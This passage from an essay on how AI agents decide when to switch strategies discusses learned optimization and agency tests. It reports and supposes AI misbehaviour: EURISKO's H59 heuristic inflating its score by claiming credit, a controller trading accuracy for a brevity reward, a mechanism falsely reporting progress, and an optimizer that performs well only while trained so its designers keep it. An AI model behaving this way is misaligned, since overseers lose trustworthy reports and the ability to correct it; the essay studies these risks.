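The second step lets the model finish an approach to test whether it was promising, so no judge has to guess. The table gives the change in average accuracy over four tests, in percentage points, with the change in length in brackets.

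| Model | Nearly banning the words | Delaying the words | SteadyThought |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −3.0 (−42%) | +0.5 (−1%) | +1.9 (−30%) |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.9 (−22%) | +1.8 (−1%) | +4.0 (−34%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −3.9 (−26%) | +1.2 (0%) | +2.3 (−19%) |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.8 (−18%) | +0.1 (+1%) | +2.9 (−20%) |

Before this training, the models were like the agent that gives up on method A after three failures, when A is still the better choice. After it, they could still change course when they had made a mistake. When Peng and colleagues made two of the models continue from a wrong start, the smallest recovered in 20.3% of cases, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B in 26.6%, up from 23.5%. The same two models also wrote 38% and 58% less on a Chinese mathematics test and became more accurate, which shows that they had learned more than to avoid certain English words.

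### A network that paces

Researchers can examine how a learned switch works more closely in a much smaller network. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a network with 1.29 million parameters to play the game. The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step.

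The researchers argue that the network circles to give itself time to plan. Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level, before any push that could ruin it. They decoded the network's planned moves from its activations and found that the plans were worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual while it lasted. When they made the network wait six steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

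They also retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving. The lower this penalty was, the more often the network stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent stalling stayed about the same. Judged by the value of computation, stalling can be sensible. A four-step circle loses 0.4 points and finishing a level earns 10, so ignoring other rewards, the circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points. But the network also walks in circles after it has made a level impossible, so circling is not always a way to gain time for planning.

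Extra time helps because the network can revise its plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that a network of this type solves more levels if it has to stand still at the start, which is a sign of planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the revision happens. For each square and direction, the network holds numbers that are high if it plans to push a box that way from that square. Its weights extend each planned path step by step, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, the numbers at that end become negative. The same weights spread the negative numbers back along the path, erasing it so that another path can take over.

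If two paths from a box are equally good, the one with slightly higher numbers suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active. Such competition can change the plan without a separate part that decides, as in the earlier example of two tendencies with strengths 9 and 1. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. These mechanisms explain how the network drops a path, but not what makes it start pacing.

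### Location and origin

In the Sokoban network, the mechanism for changing plans is spread across the weights that make them. The evidence for language models is less direct. Researchers can change how often a model backtracks by shifting its activations along one direction, but this does not mean that the decision happens there. The directions for backtracking and confidence look like inputs to the decision. Researchers can change each one separately, but the rest of the mechanism may be spread across the network.

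Where the mechanism comes from depends on how the model was trained. Ward and colleagues found a cue for backtracking in the base model Llama-3.1-8B, but a hybrid that Venhoff and colleagues built from that model and its distilled version recovered almost none of the gap between the two. Both results could hold if the base model learned the cue in its original training and distillation taught it to backtrack in response. Steering the base model would then not be enough, because it has not learned to respond to the cue.

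Distillation can also teach a model two ways of working without teaching it when to use each. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on both straightforward solutions and solutions with backtracking. The first few words of an answer largely determined which style a model followed, and the style depended more on irrelevant wording than on the structure of the problem. The models backtracked too little on arithmetic with altered rules and too much on factual questions, where they did better if the answer began with a word like "To".

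Reinforcement learning seems to act more on the timing. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on a model that already backtracked. Training on worked examples reduced its backtracking frequency from 24.2 to 14.4, with drops in both correct and incorrect attempts. Reinforcement learning left the overall frequency almost unchanged but shifted backtracking towards problems the model could solve. This fits the hybrid experiment, in which models trained by reinforcement learning differed from their base models mainly in when they used methods they already had. But reinforcement learning can also teach the methods themselves. The Sokoban network had no earlier training, so it learned both its planning and its pauses from reward.

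## Is the switching mechanism an optimizer?

Reinforcement learning optimized the Sokoban network's pauses, but this doesn't make the network an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

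Whether a switching mechanism is more like the designer or the cap depends on what counts as an optimizer. There are at least three tests, and they give different results for several of the mechanisms described so far.

### Searching through options

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program that examines possible moves and scores the resulting positions does this kind of search. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, so one system can be an optimizer while another that behaves identically is not.

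The updating agent's switching mechanism is an optimizer in a limited sense, because it works out the chance of success for methods A and B and picks the method with the higher chance. The counting agent's mechanism is not an optimizer, because it has a tally and a limit but no score for either method. If the updating agent calculated once and kept only the rule "ten failures, then change", its mechanism would no longer be an optimizer, even though it would still switch at the same moment.

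*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a harder case, a controller for language-model agents that use tools. At each decision point, a trained network predicts the utility of each available intervention, and the controller proposes the one with the highest prediction. This resembles a search over a few options, except that the controller doesn't work out what each intervention would lead to. The researchers did that earlier, when they collected training data by copying an agent partway through a task, forcing one intervention, letting the agent finish alone and grading the result.

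Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. It seems best to count a mechanism as an optimizer only if it computes something about the consequences of its options. Otherwise, almost any network that ranks its possible outputs would nearly qualify.

### Steering without a search

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, thinks the search definition leaves out too much. Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two kinds. A *selection* process can try any option and get feedback on it, and only its final choice matters. A *control* process follows a single path, where every choice matters and can change what is possible later.

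A thermostat is a simple controller, with a sensor, a way to act on the room and a rule for correcting the temperature. A guided missile may also have a model of where its target is, but it can calculate its course from formulas. Both steer towards an outcome, but they fail the search test because neither needs to compare alternatives. A chess program both steers and searches, because it controls a game by selecting among simulated moves.

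This suggests a control test, which a mechanism passes if it uses feedback from the system it is steering to keep that system heading towards some outcome. The test is loose, since Demski offers no formal definition and raises the possibility that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

The distinction is useful here because a switching mechanism often controls a search. In Hay and colleagues' Go program, simulating moves is selection, since the program can simulate any move and only the one it plays affects the game. But choosing which move to simulate next is control, because each simulation uses computing time that the program cannot get back. Demski points out that such a controller can run its own search, for example by planning which test would give the most information. So switching is usually a control task, and a mechanism may or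 may not use search to do it.

### Changing what a switch achieves

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a causal test for agents, which they define as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on the middle of three icy squares moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse could learn this, it would choose left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

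To apply the test to the two agents with methods A and B, suppose B's success rate rises from 10% to 16% and both agents learn of it.

| Failures with A | Chance that the next try at A works | Better method if B works 10% of the time | Better method if B works 16% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.4% | A | A |
| 4 | 15.7% | A | B |
| 10 | 9.8% | B | B |

The updating agent now switches after four failures instead of ten, while the counting agent still switches after three. Of the two, only the updating agent's switching mechanism therefore passes.

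Measuring performance at a single success rate would not show whether the switching mechanism is an optimizer. When B succeeds 16% of the time, the updating agent needs 5.99 tries on average and the counting agent needs 6.00. When B succeeds 16.5% of the time, both agents switch after three failures, and the counting agent's rule is optimal by accident.

The test has two further conditions. First, the system must be able to learn about the change, since an updating agent that still believed B worked 10% of the time would still wait for ten failures. Second, the system must adapt because of what its choice achieves. If the updating agent knows that a coin toss will determine the method whatever it chooses, B's success rate should stop affecting its choice. If it still switched earlier when B improved, it would be reacting to the success rate itself and not to the effect of switching.

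Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would keep turning the heater on in a cold room even if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning. The training process would adapt the policy to such a change, but the finished policy is frozen and generally would not adapt by itself.

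*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the verdict depends on how someone draws the causal model. Kenton and colleagues' method needs "mechanism variables", which describe how the ordinary variables depend on one another, but they don't define what makes something a mechanism variable. The same system can be drawn with or without them, and the method may find an agent in only one of the drawings. For the counting agent, one could treat the limit of three as a fixed fact or as something the programmer chose after considering B.

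This is a serious objection if the test is meant to settle whether something is an agent. It matters less for comparing switching mechanisms, provided we state what stays fixed. The counting agent alone and the counting agent with its programmer are different systems, so the test can classify them differently. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also describes the full method as theoretical and not usable in practice. For a small mechanism, though, we can often change one payoff and see what happens.

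### Seven verdicts

The table applies the tests to mechanisms from earlier sections as they run, with no retraining or redesign.

| Switching mechanism | Searches through options? | Steers by feedback? | Adapts if its choices have different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed restart schedule | No, it follows a list | Barely, since it responds only to success | No, the list never changes |
| VOC maximizer | Yes, it scores possible computations | Yes | Yes, if it learns of the change |
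| Plan filter with a fixed override | No, it applies set conditions | Yes, in a simple way | No, the conditions stay the same |
| MetaCtrl's controller | Undecided | Yes, it reads the reasoning so far | Undecided |
| Google's gate | Probably not | Yes, it responds to what has happened so far | Probably not |
| Meta's deliberating controller | Yes, in writing | Yes, it reads the workers' results | Probably, but untested |
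| Backtracking in a reasoning model | Undecided | Yes, confidence affects it | Undecided |

The VOC maximizer is the clearest example of an optimizer. Even its myopic version passes the search test, because it scores each computation by its expected effect on utility. To pass the causal test, it also needs forecasts that can change, which Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent lacked.

The VOC maximizer can pass the test without being a second agent inside the first. Kenton and colleagues' method groups decisions by the utility they serve, so it would assign the switching decisions and the object-level decisions to one agent. They consider this grouping a mistake when a human and a robot share a utility, but it seems reasonable for two parts of one program.

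A plan filter may control whether a search starts without doing any searching itself. In Tileworld, the override only determines whether deliberation starts. Its margin would stay at 3 points even if deliberation suddenly took ten times as long, so it fails the causal test. An override that adjusted itself, as Bratman and colleagues suggest, could pass.

Wen and colleagues measured which actions MetaCtrl's controller chose, but not how it chose them. The controller might internally compare the likely results of stopping and continuing. It worked well with reasoners it had not seen in training, but this doesn't show that it adapted to them, because the added sentences may have affected all the reasoners in much the same way. A better test would be to swap the sentences behind "fast-think" and "stop-think" and check whether the controller, which can read the resulting text, changes its choices.

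Kobayashi and colleagues' results contain no evidence that Google's gate compares the outcome of keeping the current code with that of replacing it. The gate also stayed fixed when rewards arrived, so it probably fails the causal test too.

Meta's controller lists options and weighs them against the remaining budget. Dahal and colleagues call this a qualitative assessment, which is enough for the search test because the definition doesn't require numerical scores. The written comparison may not determine the choice, since a language model might choose an option first and then write reasons for it. If the controller learned that its workers had become bad at checking proofs, it would probably assign them fewer checks, but it cannot change its four-stage cycle.

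Reasoning models are the hardest case. A model can search by writing out one approach, judging it and trying another, but this doesn't explain why it abandons a particular approach. Cheng and colleagues' steering experiments show that confidence affects the decision, which is evidence of control. But none of the experiments described earlier found the network comparing the value of continuing with an approach to the value of leaving it. Researchers could run the causal test by telling a model that each new approach will use up half its remaining tokens and seeing whether it backtracks less.

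### Optimization in training and at run time

Several of these mechanisms do little or no searching themselves, but the process that produced them did a lot. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes direct from amortised optimization. A direct optimizer works out a good response when it meets a situation, as a chess program does by searching. Amortised optimization learns a mapping from situations to good responses beforehand. Using the mapping then takes little computation, and the effort of learning it is spread over all the later uses. Hansen and Zilberstein's table of stopping decisions works similarly, though they calculate it instead of learning it.

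*RISE* (2026) shows how a mechanism can learn an amortised version of VOC. A planner imagines the future one step at a time, and a gate determines whether it should imagine another. For training, the researchers score the plan at every depth, which lets them calculate the best gain still available from depth *h*:

g*(*h*) = max over later depths *j* of [(*q*ⱼ − *q*ₕ) − λ(*c*ⱼ − *c*ₕ)]

Here *q* is the quality of the plan, *c* is the amount of computation so far, and λ is the penalty per unit of computation. Suppose the quality is 50 after one step, 52 after two and 60 after three, and each step uses one unit of computation. With λ at 3, stopping after the second step instead of the first would change the total by 2 − 3 = −1, and stopping after the third would change it by 10 − 6 = 4. The target is the larger value, 4, so the gate should learn to continue. With λ at 6, the larger value is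 10 − 12 = −2, so the gate should learn to stop.

At run time the gate receives only the steps so far and λ, predicts the target, and continues if the prediction is positive. The researchers compared stopping points earlier, when they prepared the training data. But because λ is an input, the gate can stop earlier without retraining when computation is penalised more heavily. An amortised mechanism can therefore adapt to changes that its training prepared it for.

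The gate in *When to Refine* (2026) is simpler. After five rounds of planning, it combines three measurements into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is at least about 0.397, planning continues to round 15; otherwise it stops. The gate doesn't search, although the planner it controls does. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) also separates the gate from the search. The researchers froze a planner modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, then used reinforcement learning to train a gate that sets how long the planner searches. The gate did better than fixed budgets and simple rules in all five test environments. Finding a search in an agent therefore doesn't show that its switching mechanism searches.

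Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when training would produce a system that searches for itself. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training can supply P bits in total, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Producing a system that can do *x* bits of search in each situation uses up *f*(*x*) of the training, and the rest goes into tuning rules for the N situations. Training then favours the *x* that maximizes

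(P − *f*(*x*))/N + *x*

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search at run time uses up 100 bits of training. Training can then produce a system with either 10 bits of search or 1,000/N bits of tuning for each of N kinds of situation. The two are equal when N is 100. Tuning is better below that number and search is better above it. For example, tuning gives 50 bits per kind when there are 20 kinds, but only 1 bit when there are 1,000.

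By this reasoning, a switching mechanism for one narrow task will probably be a set of tuned rules, while one that handles proofs, programs and puzzles would benefit more from search. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a penalty on running time to favour rules worked out in advance. This matters for switching mechanisms because they may have to act after every paragraph or even every token. MetaCtrl's reward counts only the reasoner's tokens, so it does not penalise the controller's own computation.

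A trained system can also learn to do direct optimization itself. Conjecture notes that for some problems, the best mapping to learn may be one that solves each problem from scratch. It expects this to be difficult in a single pass through a network, which has a fixed number of steps and little support for branching. It would be easier over several passes if the model can write something down and read it later, as reasoning models do. The Sokoban network is an example that doesn't rely on writing, since it revises its plans as it plays. However, the part of that network that plans may not be the part that starts a pause.

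A training process can pass the causal test even if the controller it produces fails. When Wen and colleagues halved the penalty for wrong answers, a newly trained controller shortened the reasoning on competition problems by 65% instead of 58%. Google's training process also produced a different gate when Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together. In both cases, training under new conditions produced different behavior, but an already trained controller would have kept its old behavior.

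### Whether it matters where the computation happened

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described agents as systems moved by reasons, an idea that Kenton and colleagues' definition builds on. In the same spirit, one could reply that where the computation took place makes no difference. A tree can be said to try to catch sunlight even though its effective shape came entirely from evolution. Likewise, a controller may stop a line of reasoning because stopping is beneficial, whether that result was computed by the controller or during training. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, since they think the relevant system for detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the process that created it.

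The reply is convincing as long as conditions stay as they were when the computation was done. The universal restart schedule is an extreme case because its proof covers every Las Vegas algorithm, so its guarantee still holds without recalculation when one such algorithm replaces another.

The stored rule "ten failures, then change" has no such protection. It is optimal when B works 10% of the time. When B works 16% of the time, the rule needs 6.25 tries on average, the same to two decimal places as using B from the start. The counting agent needs 6.00, and the updating agent needs 5.99 because it recalculates.

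The same thing happens in larger systems. *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026) describes learned gates that divide questions among several language models. If someone replaces one of the models, the thresholds "silently misfire" because they were optimized for the old model's outputs. A correction fitted on just 64 questions fixes this without changing the rest of the system.

Many systems think longer when they are uncertain, and *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) identifies a problem with this that recalibration may not solve. Thinking longer helps if the uncertainty comes from having several workable options, since trying more of them can reveal the best. If it comes from missing evidence, further attempts can make the result worse. A gate that learned to continue when uncertain on the first kind of task would therefore continue when it should stop on the second, however accurately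 it measured uncertainty. A mechanism that predicted the effect of further thought in each case could handle both, provided its predictions were good.

Direct optimization is also riskier because, according to Conjecture, a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortised one is likely to stay close to what it learned. A searching mechanism can therefore find a good switch that nobody trained it to make, or a bad one that nobody has seen before. Which it finds depends on its search objective, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that training does not guarantee that this is the objective its designers chose.

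## Can the switching mechanism have goals of its own?

A designer can give a switching mechanism a goal of its own by penalizing computation too heavily. Whether such a goal can arise without anyone putting it there is a harder question. Switching strategies at the wrong time is weak evidence on its own, because at least two other faults have the same effect.

### Three faults that look alike

Suppose a controller learns from a reward like MetaCtrl's, which gives 1 for a correct answer, up to 0.5 more for brevity, and −1 for a wrong answer. Partway through a problem, the reasoner has an 80% chance of being right if it stops now, and a correct answer would earn the full bonus. If it continues, it has a 90% chance of being right but gets no bonus. The expected rewards are

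stop: 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0

continue: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

Stopping earns the higher expected reward, but a user who wants only correctness would continue. In general, if continuing succeeds with probability *q*, stopping earns more whenever it succeeds with probability above 0.8*q*. Here that threshold is 72%, so the controller could give up almost 18 percentage points of accuracy for the bonus. A user who also values brevity might prefer to stop. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one −1, stopping is better once brevity adds more than 0.25 to the value of a right answer.

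Three quite different controllers could all stop at this point:

- A *biased switch* aims only at correctness but wrongly estimates that continuing would lower the chance of a right answer to 75%.
- A *switch trained on a different objective* has learned from the reward to stop once an answer appears. It has a habit and compares nothing.
- A *switch that pursues a different objective* predicts the accuracy and length that each option would lead to, scores them by the reward formula, and picks the higher score.

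Two changes would separate them: giving the controller the correct figure of 90%, and adding an action that passes the remaining work to a second model whose tokens do not count towards the length. With that action, the answer would be right 90% of the time and still earn the full bonus, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.25.

| Controller | After learning the correct figure | After the new action becomes available |
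|---|---|---|
| Biased switch | Continues | Has no reason to use it for its lower token count |
| Switch trained on a different objective | Still stops | Probably ignores it until further training |
| Switch that pursues a different objective | Still stops, because 1.0 is more than 0.8 | Uses it, if it can predict the effect |

Only the last controller has a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some objective, and that even their bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. So a controller acting as if brevity were its goal is little evidence that it has that goal.

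The existing MetaCtrl experiments do not distinguish between the last two controllers. When Wen and colleagues doubled the brevity bonus, accuracy fell below the reasoner's own level on four of five tests. We would expect this result from either a learned habit or a controller that weighs brevity against correctness at every step. Nobody has tried changes like those in the table to find out which it is.

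### A heuristic that collected credit

A rule too simple to have goals can still behave as though it sought reward. The classic case comes from EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to discover new concepts and new heuristics (rules of thumb) for finding more of them. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program chose a topic, such as games or number theory, then a task within that topic, then a heuristic to apply. Every heuristic had a score called Worth, up to 1,000, meant to reflect how useful it had been. Other things being equal, the program chose heuristics with higher Worth.

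One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what it was doing so well. Close monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Suppose each good conjecture adds 10 points to the Worth of every heuristic listed as its discoverer. If EURISKO makes 20 good conjectures, a heuristic that found two of them gains 20 points, while H59 gains 200 by adding its name to all 20, without finding any. Nothing in Lenat's description suggests that H59 represented its own Worth or predicted that adding its name would raise that Worth.

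EURISKO was good at finding gaps in rules. In a naval wargame, each hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and 1982, though Lenat had weeded out bad heuristics and claimed 60% of the credit for the first win. H59 exploited a similar gap in EURISKO's own scoring. Unlike the wargame exploit, which served the goal of winning, this served no goal that Lenat had given the program.

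By the distinction above, H59 did not have a goal of its own. If Lenat had moved the credits to a different list, H59 would presumably have kept adding its name to the old one. But EURISKO was still producing new heuristics, and one of them might have written its name to the new list and risen the same way. The process of creating and scoring heuristics could therefore adapt to the change, even though H59 could not. Lenat reports that this kind of trick was particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

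Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, treat EURISKO as an ecosystem in which heuristics compete. They identify "self-rewarding" as its *evolutionarily stable* strategy, meaning that no rival can invade once the strategy is common. They point out that this kind of analysis needs no assumptions about motives or values, although it is natural to talk as if the competitors were trying to survive.

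Another of EURISKO's heuristics shows how misleading it can be to describe heuristics as having goals. The heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. When EURISKO applied it, that heuristic was one of the first to be eliminated. It led to its own removal, so it was not pursuing a goal of staying in use.

Lenat covers H59 in one paragraph and does not report whether its high Worth made EURISKO's other choices worse. It may be possible to find out more from EURISKO's code, which was found in 2023 among Lenat's old Stanford files, according to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*.

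### An argument for divergent goals

H59 shows that selection can reward the wrong behaviour. To get from there to a switching mechanism that pursues the wrong objective takes a longer argument, with four premises:

1. The agent leaves switching to a part that works from a narrower objective than the agent's whole goal.
2. That part searches for choices that score well on its objective.
3. Training does not fully determine the objective, so it can differ from the agent's goal without lowering performance in training.
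4. The part later meets situations where its objective and the agent's goal favour different choices, and it can act on the difference.

If all four hold, the switching mechanism has a goal of its own that nobody intended.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that someone might build an agent whose parts work against one another partly because large tasks need subgoals. An agent that builds houses might create a part that deals only with stairs. This stair-builder should care about stairs only as parts of houses, but giving it the whole goal would put a second house-builder inside the first. It needs a smaller objective, which can diverge from the larger one. The paper describes the difficulty as getting a part to do X rather than convince the wider system that it is doing X.

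Suppose a mathematician's assistant program is choosing between two approaches to a theorem, and its switching mechanism aims to maximize lemmas proved per hour, as a stand-in for progress. Approach A yields a small lemma every hour but can never prove the theorem. Approach B yields nothing for ten hours and then has an even chance of proving it. The mechanism will stay with A and report good progress.

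One objection to the idea that a switching mechanism has its own goals is that it may not be a separate part of the agent. In a reasoning model, the same network writes both the algebra and the "Wait" that signals a change of approach. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a learned optimizer as a subagent inside a network, because they mean that the network itself carries out an optimization. Their argument therefore leads most directly to a whole agent with the wrong goal, rather than a switching mechanism whose goals conflict with its agent's. Still, sharing a network does not rule out a second objective. A chess program can use the same code for judging positions both to pick moves and to save time on the clock. The objection also does not apply to controllers like MetaCtrl's, which are separate models with their own training.

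Some tasks are too simple to need search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, where a few rules produce perfect play and a more elaborate method would gain nothing in training. Many switching problems may be similar. A controller that only chooses when to stop may do nearly as well with a few learned cues as with search, especially if the process it controls already searches. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that when designers build search into a system, the system benefits less from learning to do more of it. Search may also be hard to learn because training improves a network in small steps, and half of a search procedure may be useless.

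However, search can be the simpler solution. A network could get through one long maze by storing every turn, but a general method for finding paths may take less space. If training favours compact solutions, it might produce the general method even from a single maze. This is another reason to expect search in controllers that handle many kinds of task. Such a controller may also already be a capable language model, so the mechanism that chooses among actions may be complex even if the list of actions is short.

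Training may not determine which goal a controller learns. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would do equally well. They would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors, or with red things that are not doors. A controller could be in the same position if, throughout its training, reasoners boxed an answer only when they had finished the solution. "Stop when the problem is solved" and "stop when there is a box" would then earn the same reward, but they could lead to different behavior with a reasoner that boxes its first guess.

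The wrong objective can even have an advantage, because it may take less work to apply. Evolution favoured reproduction, but a child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts. A child who cared only about reproducing would have to work out that a sore toe slightly lowers its chances twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues infer that a penalty on running time makes learned search less likely, but that if search does arise, the penalty favours objectives that are quick to evaluate over accurate ones.

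An objective that is easy to evaluate can also create bad incentives. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It cleans well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A switching mechanism that aimed to rescue the agent from failing approaches could likewise meet its objective by letting the agent start approaches that will fail.

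Designers may be able to choose the objective themselves by writing the search and training only its predictions, as in programs that estimate VOC. Demski and Garrabrant agree that the problem may not be very hard for parts that people design completely. But they doubt that designers can specify every part this way, since solving a hard problem requires trial and error at some point. Hubinger and colleagues point out that learned predictions of value can also fail in unfamiliar situations.

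Conditions after training always differ somewhat from conditions during it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a difference too small to matter to an ordinary program may matter a great deal to a capable optimizer, which could notice and use it. In the extreme case, the optimizer understands that it is in training and, until it sees signs that training is over, performs well only so that its designers keep it.

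Most switching mechanisms probably receive too little information to have goals of their own. Google's gate, for instance, takes only one frozen model's activity as input and has no obvious way to represent its designers, let alone deceive them. If a mechanism can only stop or continue, the worst it can do is waste time or stop too early.

A simple output can do more than that last point implies, because what a mechanism can influence matters at least as much as how many actions it has. Suppose an agent drafts ten plans in turn and carries out the first one its switching mechanism lets it finish. The mechanism cannot write any of the plans, but it can choose among all ten by interrupting the others. Similarly, H59 needed only the ability to add a name to a list, because the list happened to affect its score.

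Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory, and in 2019 they did not think existing systems produced dangerous learned optimizers. Their argument and Demski and Garrabrant's suggest that a switching mechanism could have goals that differ from the agent's, but they don't show that this is likely. The premises of these arguments apply best when a capable model, trained separately from the agent, controls many kinds of work and can affect how people or programs evaluate it. MetaCtrl's controller meets only some of these conditions, since it works on short problems with checkable answers and has no access to the code that scores it.

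### Whether planning absorbs the switch

The argument assumes that the switching mechanism remains distinct as the agent becomes more capable. In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, the AI alignment writer Thane Ruthenis imagines a case in which this would not hold. A network learning to play platform games starts with fixed reactions, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. If the height of its jump varies between levels, it learns to measure the height and adjust. Later levels combine abilities in too many ways to memorize. In one level, jumping also fires a shot, so the player must not jump near fragile vases or attack while standing under spikes.

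The network needs some standard of good play to work out new reactions for each combination, and this standard becomes its goal. It first tries things out in the game, then in an internal model of the game, and eventually uses the model to plan. At the start, the old reactions outweigh the plans. But planning keeps taking the network into new situations, and plans can adapt to these while fixed reactions can't. Training therefore gives planning more and more weight, until planning can rewrite most of the reactions.

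A switching rule such as "give up after three failures" would therefore start as one of the fixed reactions. Once the agent could plan, it could consider whether three is the right number for the task and change it if not. The switching mechanism would then serve the same goal as the planning, much as a VOC maximizer serves the agent's goal.

Ruthenis calls the story highly speculative and expects many details to be wrong. The story also allows for conflict during training, because several "baby optimizers" might develop in different parts of a network at once. Ruthenis guesses that with unlimited training, one would win or they would merge. But real training is limited, and nothing in the story determines which one would win. If the switching mechanism were the first part to learn to search, its objective might become the goal of the whole agent. The agent's parts would then no longer conflict,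 but they would all pursue the wrong goal.

Planning can also take over only the parts of the switching mechanism that it can change. The reasoner that MetaCtrl controls cannot rewrite the controller, however well it plans. Even within one network, planning every switch would take time, so a planner would have reason to keep some quick rules and examine them only occasionally. Ruthenis notes that people can train new habits but cannot alter the more basic features of their minds. Someone who plans to work on a difficult proof all afternoon may still feel an urge to drop it after ten minutes.

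One could test how far this absorption has gone by telling a reasoning model that only correctness matters and that it has no token limit. If planning controls its switches, the model should continue in cases like the one above, where stopping gives an 80% chance of being right and continuing gives 90%. If it understands the instruction and has accurate estimates of these chances but still stops, something other than its planning is controlling the switch. That could be a separate goal, but it could just as well be a habit left over from training.

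## Predicting an agent from its goals and from its switching mechanism

If planning controlled all of an agent's switches, an observer could predict much of the agent's behaviour from its goal. Suppose a friend wants to catch the 9:15 train. Anyone who knows this can predict that the friend will wait a while for the bus and then call a taxi. The prediction doesn't require a theory of how the friend thinks, but it does assume that the bus and the taxi are the only ways to the station, that the friend knows the timetable, that comparing the two options takes only a moment, and that the friend will switch to the taxi once it becomes the better option.

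### When a goal is enough

Prediction from a goal is reliable under three conditions:

- The observer knows the agent's options and beliefs.
- Thinking takes the agent little time or effort.
- The agent switches when another strategy has a higher expected value.

The updating agent with methods A and B meets all three, so an observer can predict that it will leave A after exactly ten failures. The table varies one thing at a time. Every agent in the table wants to succeed in as few tries as possible, and the averages assume that A is actually sound 90% of the time.

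| Agent | Leaves A after | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| The updating agent | 10 failures, for B | 7.0 |
| The same, but it knows a method C that works 15% of the time | 5 failures, for C | 6.2 |
| The same, but it starts out 99% sure that A is sound | 21 failures, for B | 7.6 |
| The same, but it saves effort by recalculating only after every eighth failure | 16 failures, for B | 7.2 |
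| The counting agent | 3 failures, for B | 8.1 |

An observer might learn about method C, or about the agent's confidence in A, without studying how the agent switches. But the habit of recalculating after every eighth failure and the count of three belong to the switching mechanism, and the observer couldn't infer them from the goal.

Chess shows how much an agent's choices depend on the limits of its thinking. Both players want to win, know every legal move, and can see the whole board. In principle these facts determine which moves are best, but no player can search far enough to find out, so the move depends on which lines the player happened to examine and when the player stopped looking.

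The condition about expected value fails for the overtrained rat and for the bold and cautious agents in Tileworld. It would also fail for a switching mechanism that had its own goal.

The slowest agent to leave A waits seven times as long as the fastest (middle column), but the average number of tries only ranges from 6.2 to 8.1 (last column). The goal is therefore a fair guide to how long the agents take, but not to when they change method.

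### Predictable results and unpredictable routes

The gap between how well we can predict an agent's results and how well we can predict its methods may grow as the agent becomes more capable. A spectator can be nearly certain that a grandmaster will beat a beginner but can't say which moves will do it, since anyone who could foresee every move could play as well as the grandmaster. If the beginner stops one attack, the grandmaster finds another, so the result hardly depends on any particular attack working.

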